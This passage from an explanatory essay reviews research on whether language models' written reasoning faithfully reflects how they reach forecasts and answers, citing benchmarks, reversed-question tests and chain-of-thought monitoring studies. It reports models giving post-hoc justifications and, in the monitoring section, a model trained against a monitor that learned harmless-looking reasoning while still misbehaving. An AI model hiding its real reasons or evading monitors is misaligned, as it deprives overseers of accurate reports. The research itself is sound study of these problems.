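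The fourth criterion comes closest to measuring faithfulness. A low grade on it is informative, because if Llama 4 Scout's probabilities don't follow from its arguments, something else must have affected them. A high grade is much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model that copied the market price and then wrote arguments leading to that number would also get a high grade. Similarly, nearly all the traces in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* appeared to respect the cutoff date, although the forecasts seemed to benefit from knowledge of later events.

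### Comparing the reasoning with what happened

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that uses a different standard for valid reasoning. A model forecasts the outcome of an already resolved question as if from an earlier date, using only articles published before then. In some versions of the test, it also submits a graph of the events it predicts will cause the outcome. Another AI system, with access to later articles, builds a second graph of the events that led to the actual outcome.

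The reasoning score is the share of the five most important events in the second graph that also appear in the model's graph. Events match if their descriptions are similar and their dates are within seven days of each other. When models could search for articles and build graphs, they recovered 10.8% of the key events in correct forecasts and 8.0% in incorrect ones, or about 0.54 and 0.40 events out of five. Valid reasoning, by this measure, was only weakly connected with accuracy. Building the graph did not improve the forecasts, which were 64.4% accurate with search and a graph and 68.8% accurate with search alone.

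The low scores partly reflect how hard the test is. Some key events may have happened after the forecast date, so a model would have had to predict them almost to the week. The reference graphs also contain errors. Human reviewers accepted only 68.3% of the 492 events they checked and rejected 23.0% because the event was invented, had the wrong date or did not match its source.

Even a perfect reference graph would not measure faithfulness, because it describes what caused the outcome, not what caused the model's forecast. A model that relied on a false rumour and said so would be faithful but would get no credit for citing the rumour. A model could also score well by listing all five key events when it had taken its probability from a betting site.

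### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Comparing a model's answers to two logically linked questions can reveal some unfaithful explanations that would pass a quality check. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer must be Yes and the other No. The prompts contained no planted cues.

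Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered No on 198 of 200 runs. Its stated reasoning in one run was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered No on 126 of 200 runs. Its stated reasoning in one of these was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each argument sounds reasonable alone, but the model did not apply the same standard to both questions.

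Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points over ten runs each, the model had to lean towards Yes or No on that type of question, and its wrong answers to the question it did worse on had to follow that lean. By this strict standard, the rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. A model can give consistent answers and still leave out its real reasons, so these percentages don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful.

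The contradictions could also arise because changing the order of a question leads a model to recall different facts, in which case its stated reasoning might still reflect how it reached each answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think it more likely that the model leans towards one answer from the start and then justifies it, partly because probes could detect some of the lean before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that they have not established which came first.

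Forecasting models may have a similar bias. Yang and colleagues asked five models for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, for the probability that it would not. Combining the two answers improved calibration for four of the five, which they take as a sign that models are overconfident about Yes. If a model gives 60% to an event and 55% to its opposite, its two explanations cannot both describe one consistent judgement. Comparing them would be an easy test to add to any forecasting system.

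### Whether to trust, monitor or bypass the reasoning

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues make the strongest case against relying on stated reasoning. They require a faithful explanation to be logically sound, to contain only steps that affect the answer, and to disclose everything relevant that caused it. They argue that language models' explanations will often fall short because the models process information along many parallel paths, while a written explanation describes one sequence of steps. For instance, researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with other calculations, but when explaining its answer, it said it had added the digits and carried the one.

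This argument holds explanations to a high standard. A reader can learn from an explanation which evidence would change a forecast even if it doesn't describe every internal calculation, and Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete explanation can still give enough insight for a particular task. Their advice is milder than their title, since they recommend that people keep using stated reasoning to communicate with models but not treat it as sufficient evidence of how a model works until they have verified it. Noah Siegel co-wrote both this paper and the simulatability study. The two are compatible, because explanations that remove a third of an observer's errors are informative but still leave the other two-thirds.

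Researchers who want to monitor AI systems for misbehaviour can accept even less complete explanations. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models need written reasoning to work through sufficiently hard tasks, so a monitor that reads it will sometimes catch a harmful plan, even if it misses others. The forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues tested did fairly well by that standard. When its forecasts adopted claims from fabricated articles, it nearly always mentioned the articles, so a monitor could have checked them.

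Training can stop a model's explanations from helping to predict what it will do. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write such reasoning while it continued to misbehave. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used an optional bonus for good explanations in training their forecaster, which could carry a similar risk.

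Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, propose to predict a model's behaviour without interpreting its explanation. In June 2026 they trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to predict two things from the original's prompt, reasoning and answer. The copies predicted how often the model would repeat the answer if it ran again, and how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer. The second prediction is close to the test that Sarfati and colleagues ran with news articles. If a model gives an answer on all ten runs with a passage and on four of ten without it, the passage has a score of (1.0 − 0.4)/1.0 = 0.6.

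The table gives the rank correlation between the predictions and what the model did. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same text but had no training on this model's behaviour.

| Prediction | Trained predictor | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing part of the prompt | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| How often the answer will recur | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |

Levy and colleagues conclude that written reasoning contains information about future behaviour that an ordinary reader misses. Their results support this for only one of the two predictions, the one about repeated answers, where the correlation fell from 0.568 to 0.316 when they left the reasoning out of the training and test data. For removed parts of the prompt, it fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, although they describe both losses as substantial. The predictor could identify which passages mattered almost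 as well from the question and answer alone.

The predictor also had an advantage over the two readers because it was trained on this particular model. Even so, Claude did slightly better than the predictor at predicting repeated answers on factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia (0.607 against 0.580), the dataset most like a forecast based on news. The predictor's lead was largest on artificial logic puzzles (0.627 against 0.069). The predictor needed further training before it worked well on a new kind of question.

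A company could use such a predictor to flag forecasts that probably depend on a single article, without rerunning each forecast many times. But the predictor would give a decision-maker only another number, so one who needs to know why an event is likely would still have to read the explanation.

### How people explain their own choices

People also misreport their reasons, so it may be unfair to expect perfect self-knowledge from a model. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a classic paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

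The shoppers may have been less mistaken than this suggests. If they examined the stockings from left to right and kept the last pair when they noticed no difference, position affected their choice even though they didn't value it. But Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard about an experiment often guessed the same reasons that the participants gave. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common ideas about what causes it, rather than by observing their own thoughts. The substitute explanations in the simulatability study worked nearly as well as the originals, which would make sense if models also rely on common ideas to explain their behaviour.

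A superforecaster's written rationale may therefore be no more faithful than a model's, but it is much harder to test. Researchers can rerun a model from the same starting point with one article or market price changed, whereas a person will remember having already answered the question.
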